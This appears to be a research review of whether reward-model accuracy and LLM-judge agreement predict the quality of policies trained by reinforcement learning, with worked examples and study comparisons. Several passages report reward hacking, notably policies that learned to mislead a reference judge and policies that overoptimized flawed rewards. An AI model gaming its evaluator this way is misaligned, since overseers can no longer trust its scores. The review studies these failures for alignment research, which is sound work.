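| Built on Tulu, trained only on data with different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. Eight of the models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and the one that scored 55.5 produced the highest PPO result, 60.7. Across all nine, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. With best-of-n, the correlation for the same nine is 0.71, but it falls to 0.35 without the least accurate model.

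Accuracy can detect reward models as bad as the three in the second row, which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences. The one that scored 41.4 produced a policy about three points worse than any in the first row, the one that scored 22.1 barely changed the policy, and the one that scored 6.1 damaged it badly.

A developer who tested only accuracy on human preferences would have considered the reward model in the mildest of these cases ordinary. That model, which scored 41.4 on RewardBench 2, agreed with Frick and colleagues' human votes 62.2 percent of the time, more often than four of the nine reward models in the first row.

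The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-n, but they were among the worst for PPO. Two raised the policy's score by less than two points, and the third did no better than the Tulu-based model that had scored 41.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 base model but were trained differently after that. Malik and colleagues say that the reward model should start from the same line of trained models as the policy. They ran the Llama-based models again with a weaker penalty on distance, and the gap remained. They also found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, but they did not show that this causes the poor PPO results.

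Developers who compare labeling protocols usually start every reward model from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, so the first two rows apply to them. Those rows suggest that one protocol could produce a reward model ten points more accurate than another without improving the policy. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results, in which the small judge's labels led to a less accurate reward model than the large judge's but a policy nearly as good.

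Two features of the experiment may have made the PPO results look more alike than they would in practice. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training configurations, which can hide differences, as it may have in Lee and colleagues' study. The policy may also have been near the limit of what it could learn from the preference data, since DPO training on the same data reached 60.3. A stronger policy, or a test of writing quality instead of mostly checkable tasks, might reveal differences that don't show up in these averages.

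### Benchmarks built for one purpose

The evidence that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy is stronger when the accuracy test resembles the policy's eventual task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about the knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. The reward model has to choose a culturally appropriate answer over three others.

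They used GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, then tested the policies on three sets of questions about different cultures. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60 percent of the variation in policy results ($r^2 > 0.6$, or a correlation of at least 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated version of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10 percent. Accuracy on CARB also predicted best-of-n results better.

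The contrast is useful because both benchmarks were used to predict results for the same reward models and policies. A reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer in general apparently gave little indication of whether it could teach a policy about particular cultures. Developers who validate labels with a general preference dataset could have the same problem if they want the policy for something more specialized. With a purpose-built benchmark, such as CARB or Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench, they can at least check accuracy against policies trained for that purpose.

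CARB may not be able to separate two good reward models, even with an $r^2$ above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues chose models with a wide range of benchmark scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For example, among Malik and colleagues' nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was −0.26. Adding the three models trained on flipped labels raises it to 0.88 ($r^2$ = 0.78), although the benchmark is no better at ranking the original nine.

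The choice of grader may also have favored CARB. GPT-4o rated the policies' answers on two of the three test sets, and Zhang and colleagues had used it to write many of the benchmark's questions and check the benchmark's answers. They found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on cultural knowledge. If GPT-4o gave some credit for the same features, a reward model could do well on the benchmark and produce a highly rated policy without much knowledge of the cultures involved.

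### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. The main result of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) is that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's own answers, because the gradient is then close to zero. This summary comes from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group.

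A simple case shows why. Suppose a policy chooses among a fixed list of answers to one prompt, and changing the probability of one answer affects the others only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, then change the policy's internal score for an answer, $z(y)$, at the rate

$$\frac{d z(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. An answer's probability rises if its reward is above average, and it rises faster if the policy already produces that answer often.

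Suppose every prompt has one good and one bad answer, and the policy starts by writing each half the time. Reward model X always scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.49, so its accuracy is 100 percent. Reward model Y gives one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1, but the bad answer gets the higher score on one prompt in five, so its accuracy is 80 percent.

The average reward starts at 0.5 in both cases. With X, the good answer's internal score grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With Y, the favored answer's score grows at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is 40 times as fast. By the time Y's policy writes its favored answer 90 percent of the time, it gives the good answer to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of prompts. After the same amount of training, X's policy has reached 52 percent. X's policy eventually does better because it approaches 100 percent while Y's approaches 80, but it needs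 about 19 times as much training to overtake Y's.

This problem doesn't affect best-of-n, because X would pick the good answer whenever both were available, however small the gap. This is one reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-n results better than PPO results, as Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found.

Multiplying X's rewards by 40 would solve the problem in this example. It would not help a reward model whose scores for different answers are far apart on some prompts and nearly equal on others, because the prompts with widely spread scores would still dominate training. GRPO rescales the rewards within each prompt, which should help more, but it also magnifies small differences that are only noise.

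The spread of the scores also depends on the policy. Benchmarks often compare answers from many different language models, and a reward model may distinguish those easily but give almost the same score to everything one policy writes. A reward model with the same benchmark accuracy could therefore work well for training one policy and poorly for another. This might contribute to the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' results, but they did not report how much the rewards varied across the policy's answers.

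### Harmless and helpful mistakes

Accuracy also weights every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues use the same equation to show that the effect of a mistake depends on the policy's current answers and their rewards.

If a reward model scores an answer below average, the policy becomes less likely to write it, and it usually matters little whether the correct score was slightly or far below average. The error matters more if the answer was actually the best one available, because the policy then learns to avoid it. A wrong score also has little effect, at least at first, if the policy almost never writes the answer, because the answer's probability $\pi(y)$ is close to zero.

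Some mistakes even speed up learning. Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8, and bad answers worth −1. The policy writes the excellent answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 20 percent and the bad ones 79 percent, so its average reward is −0.62. With correct rewards, the excellent answer's internal score grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, nearly 18 times as fast. The policy comes to write the mediocre answer almost every time, and its average reward approaches 0.8. The excellent answer then has an advantage of only 0.2, and the policy hardly ever writes it, so progress almost stops.

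If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward is −0.98, so only the excellent answer's internal score rises, and the policy moves toward it directly. An accuracy test would count the tie between the mediocre answer and a bad one as a mistake, but it makes the policy improve sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

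The same mechanism makes some ordinary-looking errors harmful. If a common but bad answer gets a middling reward, the policy may get stuck producing it, even if the reward model ranks an excellent answer higher. A pairwise accuracy test would count that pair as correctly ranked.

The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients, a much simpler situation than language model training. Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a real model by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, half credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. But withholding credit from mediocre answers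 is useful only if the policy sometimes finds a better one. For some pairs of instructions, half credit worked quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, presumably because the policy rarely followed both instructions and so rarely earned any reward.

### Rare mistakes and long training

A reward model can also have a very small average error on its test data and still produce a bad policy. Wen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper on this problem by Fluri and colleagues (2024), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose subtitle states the conclusion, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is how much worse the trained policy is than the best available policy.

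Suppose the starting policy writes a strange, worthless answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model gives it a score of 1 instead of 0. Every other score is right, and the best other answer is worth 0.9. The average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.001. About 0.2 percent of random answer pairs include the strange answer, so accuracy is at least 99.8 percent. But a policy that fully maximizes the reward writes the strange answer every time, so its quality falls to zero.

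Optimizing much less causes almost no harm. Best-of-16 can choose the strange answer only if it is among the 16 samples, which happens for about 1.6 percent of prompts. With best-of-1,024, the share rises to 64 percent. The harm therefore depends on how hard the developer optimizes, even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

A penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model limits this kind of damage. A policy that always writes the strange answer has a divergence equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, compared with about 1.8 for best-of-16. Whether the penalty is enough depends on its weight and on how much extra reward the reward model mistakenly gives that answer.

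A low enough average error would guarantee a good policy if there were few possible answers. For example, if every answer had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, an average error of 0.00001 would mean that no score was wrong by more than 0.01. But language models can write vastly more answers, many of them far less likely, so a test set can't rule out large mistakes on answers that training might later make common.

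This can be reconciled with Shang and colleagues' claim that mistakes on unlikely answers are harmless, because their guarantee covers only a limited period of training. They prove that such mistakes barely affect the policy during that period if the answers are unlikely enough at the start. The maximum starting probability shrinks exponentially as the period gets longer, so a rare mistake that is harmless in a short training run can be decisive in a longer one.

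### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust the accuracy score. For each prompt, they estimated the average reward of the policy's own answers. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every rejected answer below that average. For example, the reward model might give the preferred answer 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, while the policy's own answers average 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both answers less likely. Computing it requires extra samples from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

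They tested the measure on four language models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models, for a total of 156 runs. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the true reward.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware score also usually lost less of the possible improvement. The pattern was similar with other prompts, a different reference reward model, and a GPT model as the evaluator. Giving less weight to pairs of answers that the policy was unlikely to generate did not consistently help.

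Even so, the rank correlations with policy improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so none of these is reliable evidence of a relationship for any single language model. They are also well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues compared copies of one reward model with different amounts of label noise, while Shang and colleagues compared reward models from different developers, which can also differ in their base models, training data and biases.

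The adjustment can also disregard mistakes that matter. In the example with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, the preferred answer might be the best one the policy could write, yet training would make it less likely. Harm-aware accuracy can't detect this because preference labels show only which of the listed answers is better, not how good it is. It also doesn't measure how widely the rewards vary across the policy's answers, so reward model X from the earlier example would get a perfect score.

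## What happens when judges with similar agreement supply the reward directly?

A developer can leave out the reward model and have the judge score the policy's answers during training, as Lee and colleagues did with their small judge. The policy then learns from the judge's own scores rather than a reward model's approximation of them, so any difference between two judges' scores affects the policy in full.

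These experiments are a good test of whether an agreement score captures what matters about a judge, but an imperfect guide to how well the judge would label training data. A judge that only labels data scores a fixed set of answers, while one that supplies the reward also scores what the policy writes late in training, and the policy can drift toward answers the judge overrates. With a reward model in between, the policy would drift toward answers the reward model overrates, which may be different. The results can therefore show that agreement misses something important about a judge, but not how much of it would carry over to a reward model trained on the judge's labels.

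The two uses also overlap. Researchers often train a small judge on a stronger model's verdicts, which is much the same as training a reward model on AI labels.

### Judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score an answer immediately with judges that first reason in writing. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 scored examples to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The judges without reasoning learned to output only the score. The others also learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

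Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits numerical scores better than a simple count of matches:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if the judges always give the same score and 0 if they agree no better than chance. A small disagreement lowers alpha much less than a large one. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, $D_e$ is 18, so the judges typically differ by about 1.6 points at an alpha of 0.86 and about 1.3 points at an alpha of 0.90.

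Like the overall correlation in Landesberg's study, alpha can be inflated by differences between prompts, which the training algorithm, GRPO, ignores.

Training raised the alpha of the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The judges with reasoning reached 85.9 (4 billion parameters) and 89.3 (8 billion). With 738 test examples, a difference of a point or two could be sampling error, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer any of the three.

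Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. With judges that didn't reason, the reward kept rising, in most cases to the maximum of 9, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell sharply. Larger judges led to a higher peak and a later fall, but neither they nor a penalty on distance from the starting model prevented the fall. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose quickly and stayed high. However, the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead the reference judge, so their scores don't show that their answers were good.

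Variations on the judges make the weak link between agreement and the outcome clearer:

| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell sharply |
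| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with full |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Three judges have an alpha of about 86, but of the policies trained with them, one did badly, one moderately and one very well by the reference judge's standard. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was among those whose policies failed. It had received rubrics (lists of criteria that the reference judge wrote for each prompt), which raised its agreement by two points but didn't prevent the collapse. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone reasoned before scoring, but they had never learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to enough of this reasoning was essential. The full version averaged 982 tokens (words or parts of words),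 compared with 200 for the medium version and 43 for the short.

Agreement did rank some of the judges correctly. Judges that reasoned at greater length had higher agreement, and the policies trained with them scored higher. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to compare two answers instead of scoring one, the judge without reasoning matched the reference judge on 90.0 percent of pairs and led to a collapse, while the judge with reasoning matched it on 94.8 percent and led to high scores. This experiment was smaller and used only one starting policy, because pairwise judging made training take about six times as long.

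The judges without reasoning are also relevant to labeling because they are close to ordinary reward models trained on gpt-oss-120b's labels. The labels were the reference judge's own verdicts, so they agreed with it perfectly, and the resulting models imitated it well on held-out answers. The policies still ended up with low scores from the reference judge. Even perfect labels can therefore lead to a bad policy if the model trained on them fails on the unusual answers that appear late in training. However, Liu and colleagues used scores rather than pairs. They also trained the judges only on other models' answers, and a reward model trained partly on the policy's own answers might have stayed accurate for longer.

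### Agreement with a reference that can be wrong

Both the reasoning and the non-reasoning judges ended up rewarding bad answers. The problem was visible in the reference judge's scores only for the non-reasoning judges. By those same scores, the reasoning judges were a great success.

Suppose two judges have the same agreement with a reference judge on a test set, but each gives top marks to a different kind of worthless answer that the test set doesn't contain. The reference judge would reject the kind judge 1 overrates, but it also likes the kind judge 2 overrates. Training moves each policy toward the answers its judge overrates. The reference judge's scores fall for the first policy, and the developer notices. For the second policy they rise, and every measurement looks good. Adding many answers of both kinds to the test set would lower judge 1's agreement but raise judge 2's, because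 judge 2 and the reference judge would make the same mistake.

A judge that shares a reference judge's mistakes agrees with it more often, just as a judge that shares human labelers' mistakes agrees more often with their labels. If the judge supplying the reward closely imitates the reference judge, the reference judge also becomes less useful for evaluating the finished policy, because the policy has learned to exploit nearly the same weaknesses.

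The argument applies to human references too, since annotators, judges and evaluators can all share a bias toward longer answers. But people and language models probably make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem with their high-scoring policies by reading the answers. GPT-4.1, a second language model, was a less useful check because it also rated one of these policies highly on a public benchmark. Judge–human agreement therefore has an advantage over agreement with another model, but measuring it on a test set of ordinary answers would still have missed this problem.

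The experiment shows that judges with nearly equal agreement can produce very different policies, and that the reference judge's scores can't always identify the better one. It doesn't show that reasoning judges produce better policies. Either kind of judge might still have been useful in a shorter training run, which the experiment can't rule out because people did not compare the policies from before and after the change.

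Math problems don't need a fallible reference, because a program can check the final answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies on school math with rewards from judges that did not see the correct answers. The judges' approval rose in all 11 policy-judge pairs where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on held-out problems did not detectably improve. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were at least partly responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller policy did not detectably improve with either reward.

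### Accuracy, consistency, stability and tied rewards

Another measure of the judge might predict the policy's quality better than agreement does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by running the same judges under different protocols. The tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own weighted criteria. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the answer meets the first and last, the reward is 0.7.

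In the standard protocol, the judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote a critique, and then answered true or false. Zhang and colleagues changed one part of this protocol at a time, replacing true or false with a rating from 0 to 10, moving the critique after the verdict or dropping it, or having the judge assess all criteria in a single call. They used two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger gpt-oss-20b, to train two small Qwen policies with GRPO. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the finished policies on two medical and two scientific test sets.

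They collected answers and verdicts from training and measured:

- accuracy, or how closely the judge matched the combined verdicts of three stronger models
- consistency, or how often the critique supported the verdict, according to gpt-oss-120b
- repeatability, or how well five verdicts on the same answer and criterion agreed
- robustness, or how little the verdict changed when the instructions demanded stricter or looser evidence
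- tied rewards, or how many pairs of answers to the same question received exactly the same reward

The table compares each change with the standard protocol. There are 16 comparisons of policy scores (two policies, two judges and four test sets) and eight for the other measures.

| Change | Policy score | Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness | Tied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instead of true or false | Higher in 10 of 16 | Lower in 4 of 4 with the larger judge, higher in 3 of 4 with the smaller | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Fewer in 8 of 8 |
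| Critique after the verdict | Higher in 12 of 16 | Highest of the three critique options in 5 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Highest of the three critique options in 7 of 8 | More in 6 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | Higher in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 | Much lower with the smaller judge, mixed with the larger | Lower in 6 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 |

Accuracy most clearly failed to predict policy quality when the judges used ratings. Ratings made the larger judge less accurate, but policies trained on its rewards improved in seven of eight comparisons. The smaller judge usually became more accurate with ratings, but its policies improved in only three of eight. A developer who chose between the two formats by accuracy would usually have picked the worse one for either judge.

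However, the comparison is not quite fair because Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy differently for the two formats. They checked true-or-false verdicts against a majority vote, but compared ratings with the average rating from the three stronger models and gave partial credit for near misses. Accuracy and policy scores more often rose or fell together for the other two changes, which kept the true-or-false format.

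Zhang and colleagues think ratings helped because they produced fewer ties. In this study, GRPO compared eight answers to each question, and it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Ties are common even when the rewards aren't all equal. If six of the eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

But ties did not predict the effect of moving the critique. With the smaller judge, putting the critique after the verdict increased ties in all four settings, yet the policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. Even a large loss of usable comparisons evidently need not harm the policy. When gpt-oss-20b trained the Qwen3 policy on medical questions without the critique, the share of groups with completely uniform rewards rose from 6.2 to 38.8 percent, but the policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321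 under the standard protocol. Zhang and colleagues counted ties only during the first 80 steps of one training run, so the difference in ties may have narrowed later.

They think moving the critique helps because a weak judge may write a mistaken critique first and then give a verdict that fits it. This would also explain why the move raised scores by 0.018 with the smaller judge but by less than 0.001 with the larger one, averaged over the four test sets and two policies.

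Judging all criteria at once affected the smaller judge differently. It approved more criteria, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list, and gave many more answers tied scores. On the science questions, the share of groups in which all answers tied rose from 4.7 to 25.3 percent for one policy and from 2.6 to 33.8 percent for the other. Average policy scores fell by 0.012 with this judge and by 0.004 with the larger one.

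Robustness was the only measure that clearly moved with the policy scores for all three changes. It deserves further testing, but the evidence is weak because if five measures each moved up or down at random, at least one would match the policy scores on all three changes about half the time.

Most of the differences between policies are also small compared with the variation between training runs. A fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23 percent of the time, and the 16 comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy took two of the tests. The most convincing result is the improvement of up to 0.044 from moving the smaller judge's critique. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, the same change raised three scores slightly but lowered the fourth from 0.533 to 0.498.

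Judges' accuracy did not reliably predict the policy results, even though the choice of models should have helped it do so. The model that graded the policies, gpt-oss-120b, also supplied one of the three verdicts used to measure accuracy. A judge that shared gpt-oss-120b's biases would therefore look more accurate and train policies that received higher grades.

The benefit of a judge also depended on how Zhang and colleagues used it. When gpt-oss-20b picked the best of up to 40 answers, the result beat a single answer in every setting. They also tried beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the policy continues the highest-scoring ones. With the smallest search budget, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions from 55.1 to 40.5 points out of 100, and the largest budget raised it to 51.0, still below the original score. Agreement on finished answers could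 not have predicted this drop, because scoring unfinished answers is a different task.

### A small judge against a larger one

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for cheaper judges for the same kind of science question. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes "yes" or "no" for each criterion with probes on Qwen3 models of several sizes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts and left the language models unchanged.

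How a developer obtains the verdict can matter more than the model's size. On the same held-out criteria, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts matched GPT-4o's 59 percent of the time, while verdicts obtained by applying a probe to its activations matched 84 percent of the time. Most of the errors in the written verdicts were approvals of criteria that GPT-4o had marked as unmet.

Xie and colleagues mainly measured agreement on these questions with macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Averaging the two keeps a judge from scoring well by approving almost everything. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge's reward, and GPT-4o graded each trained policy's answers to 100 held-out questions.

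| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | not applicable | 0.232 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe had higher agreement than a much larger judge that gave written verdicts, and its policy scored higher, 0.643 compared with 0.594. The probe also took 2.3 hours to judge the data instead of 25. This comparison supports choosing judges by agreement, but the results for all five judges do not. The probe with the highest agreement produced the worst policy, while the judge that gave written verdicts produced the second-best policy despite having by far the lowest agreement. The rank correlation between agreement and policy score is −0.5, though five judges are too few to establish a negative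 relationship.

Several of the differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the best policy, 0.573 to 0.708, overlaps the one for the policy trained on written verdicts, 0.523 to 0.662. Only the gap between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. Xie and colleagues trained one policy per judge, so some of that gap may still come from variation between training runs.

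The agreement figures also come from slightly different probes than the ones used in reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues trained the probes for the agreement test on answers to 1,000 questions, then trained new ones for reinforcement learning on 450 answers. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, cutting the training set to between 100 and 250 questions lowered agreement by two or three points. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes differed in agreement by about as much, so the probes used in reinforcement learning may not have ranked in the same order.

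GPT-4o supplied the labels that the probes learned from and also graded the policies. This favors the probes over the judge that wrote its verdicts, which was not trained on those labels. Members of the research team also compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote which. They preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe in 72 pairs and the untrained policy in 6, which shows a clear benefit from training. They did not compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

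Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter probe failed because it gave nearly the same high reward to every answer, which left GRPO with little to learn from. Their evidence is eight groups of four answers saved at step 800, in which the probe's rewards were almost constant. Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance can slow learning, but Zhang and colleagues' policies did well even though many groups had uniform rewards.

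Overoptimization could produce the same pattern. If the policy had learned what the 8-billion-parameter probe rewards, nearly all its answers would get high rewards by step 800, while GPT-4o might still mark many criteria as unmet. The lack of variation would then result from training on a flawed reward, rather than explain why the policy learned too little. Rewards from the first steps of training would help separate the two explanations. If they were already nearly constant, the probe probably gave the policy too little to learn from, but if they varied at first, overoptimization would be more likely.

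The probes are also judges that resemble reward models trained on AI labels, since all four learned from GPT-4o's verdicts. An agreement score for GPT-4o's labels would therefore have been the same for each probe, but their policies scored between 0.506 and 0.643. That range is wider than the gap between the best probe and GPT-4o.

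## How else can a labeling protocol be validated?

A developer can test a labeling protocol more directly than by measuring its overall agreement with people. The cheap checks test for particular faults and need only judge calls or existing labels. The expensive ones train a model on the labels, so they can also reveal faults the developer didn't think to look for. The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost.

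| Check | What it needs | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answer order | Judge calls | Position bias |
| Controlled pairs | Edited answers and judge calls | A preference for length or format |
| Agreement by category and on close pairs | Existing human labels | Errors concentrated in one kind of pair |
| Labels on the policy's own answers | A few hundred new human labels | Errors on answers unlike those in public datasets |
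| Alternative annotator test | At least three annotators and 50 to 100 items | A judge that is worse than a typical annotator |
| Comparing reasons | Reference explanations and a second model | Right verdicts for the wrong reasons |
| Pilot reward model | A few thousand judge labels and small training runs | Errors that the reward model learns |
| Best-of-n | The pilot reward model and several hundred human comparisons | Bad answers with high rewards |
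| Short policy run | Reinforcement learning and human comparisons | Slow learning and early overoptimization |

### Checks that need few or no new labels

To measure position bias, a developer queries the judge in both orders and counts how often it picks the same position twice. This requires no extra queries if the protocol already averages the two orders. A high count means that many of the averaged labels are near 0.5 and carry little information. The count doesn't measure biases toward the content of answers, because those favor the same answer in either order. It is also weak evidence about training, since Lee and colleagues trained a good policy using a small judge with strong position bias.

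Controlled pairs test whether a judge is biased toward features such as length or formatting. The developer makes a second version of each of a few hundred answers, either lengthening it without adding information or putting the same text into bullet points. People should check a sample to confirm that the versions are equally good. An unbiased judge should pick the longer version about half the time, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points for 300 pairs. A harder set, in which the longer version also lacks one useful fact, shows how strongly the judge favors length over quality.

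A judge can pass this test and still supply biased training data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a judge with no preference for a feature on controlled pairs could produce labels that taught a reward model to favor it. This happened because the better answers in the training data tended to have that feature. Best-of-n sampling then amplified the bias. The developer should therefore run the same controlled pairs through the pilot reward model as well as the judge.

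Splitting the agreement score by category requires no new labels if the test set is large enough. With 100 pairs in a category and agreement near 75 percent, the margin of error is 8.5 points. That is precise enough to identify a judge that performs at chance on math, but not to rank two good prompts. Li and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions give some evidence that a weak category also harms the policy.

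Close pairs need separate attention because a judge's errors there may do more damage, as Wu's label-flip tests suggest. A developer can identify them as pairs on which annotators split or gave nearly equal ratings. Human labels are also least reliable on these pairs. If each annotator is right 65 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right only 72 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with the majority only 72 percent of the time. Agreement on close pairs is therefore more useful for comparing protocols than as an absolute measure. Neither breakdown can detect a bias that the judge shares with the annotators.

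### New human labels

Public preference datasets usually contain answers from older or different models. A more relevant test set has pairs sampled from the policy the developer plans to train. Several hundred human labels on such pairs can show whether the judge still distinguishes answers from a single model, which are often similar in quality.

Testing on the policy's own answers may not improve predictions much, since it made little difference in Wen and colleagues' experiments with reward models. The answers a policy writes before training also can't represent the ones it will write afterward. Adding answers that a pilot reward model ranks highest among 16 or 64 samples makes the test set somewhat more like those later answers.

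These scores don't establish how good a judge must be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) address this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* by comparing the judge with individual annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the others. If annotators 2 and 3 chose answer A, annotator 1 chose B and the judge chose A, the judge wins that item against annotator 1. If the judge and annotator 1 both chose A, both get credit.

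For each annotator $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats annotator $j$ if a paired t-test supports

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the judge's labels. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

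In experiments with six language models on ten datasets, at least one model passed the test on nine of the datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labeling, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68 percent of items, and the experts agreed with one another 66 percent of the time, yet GPT-4o beat none of them in the main test. Each expert had labeled only about 82 items, so a judge could fail because there was too little data to show that it was good enough.

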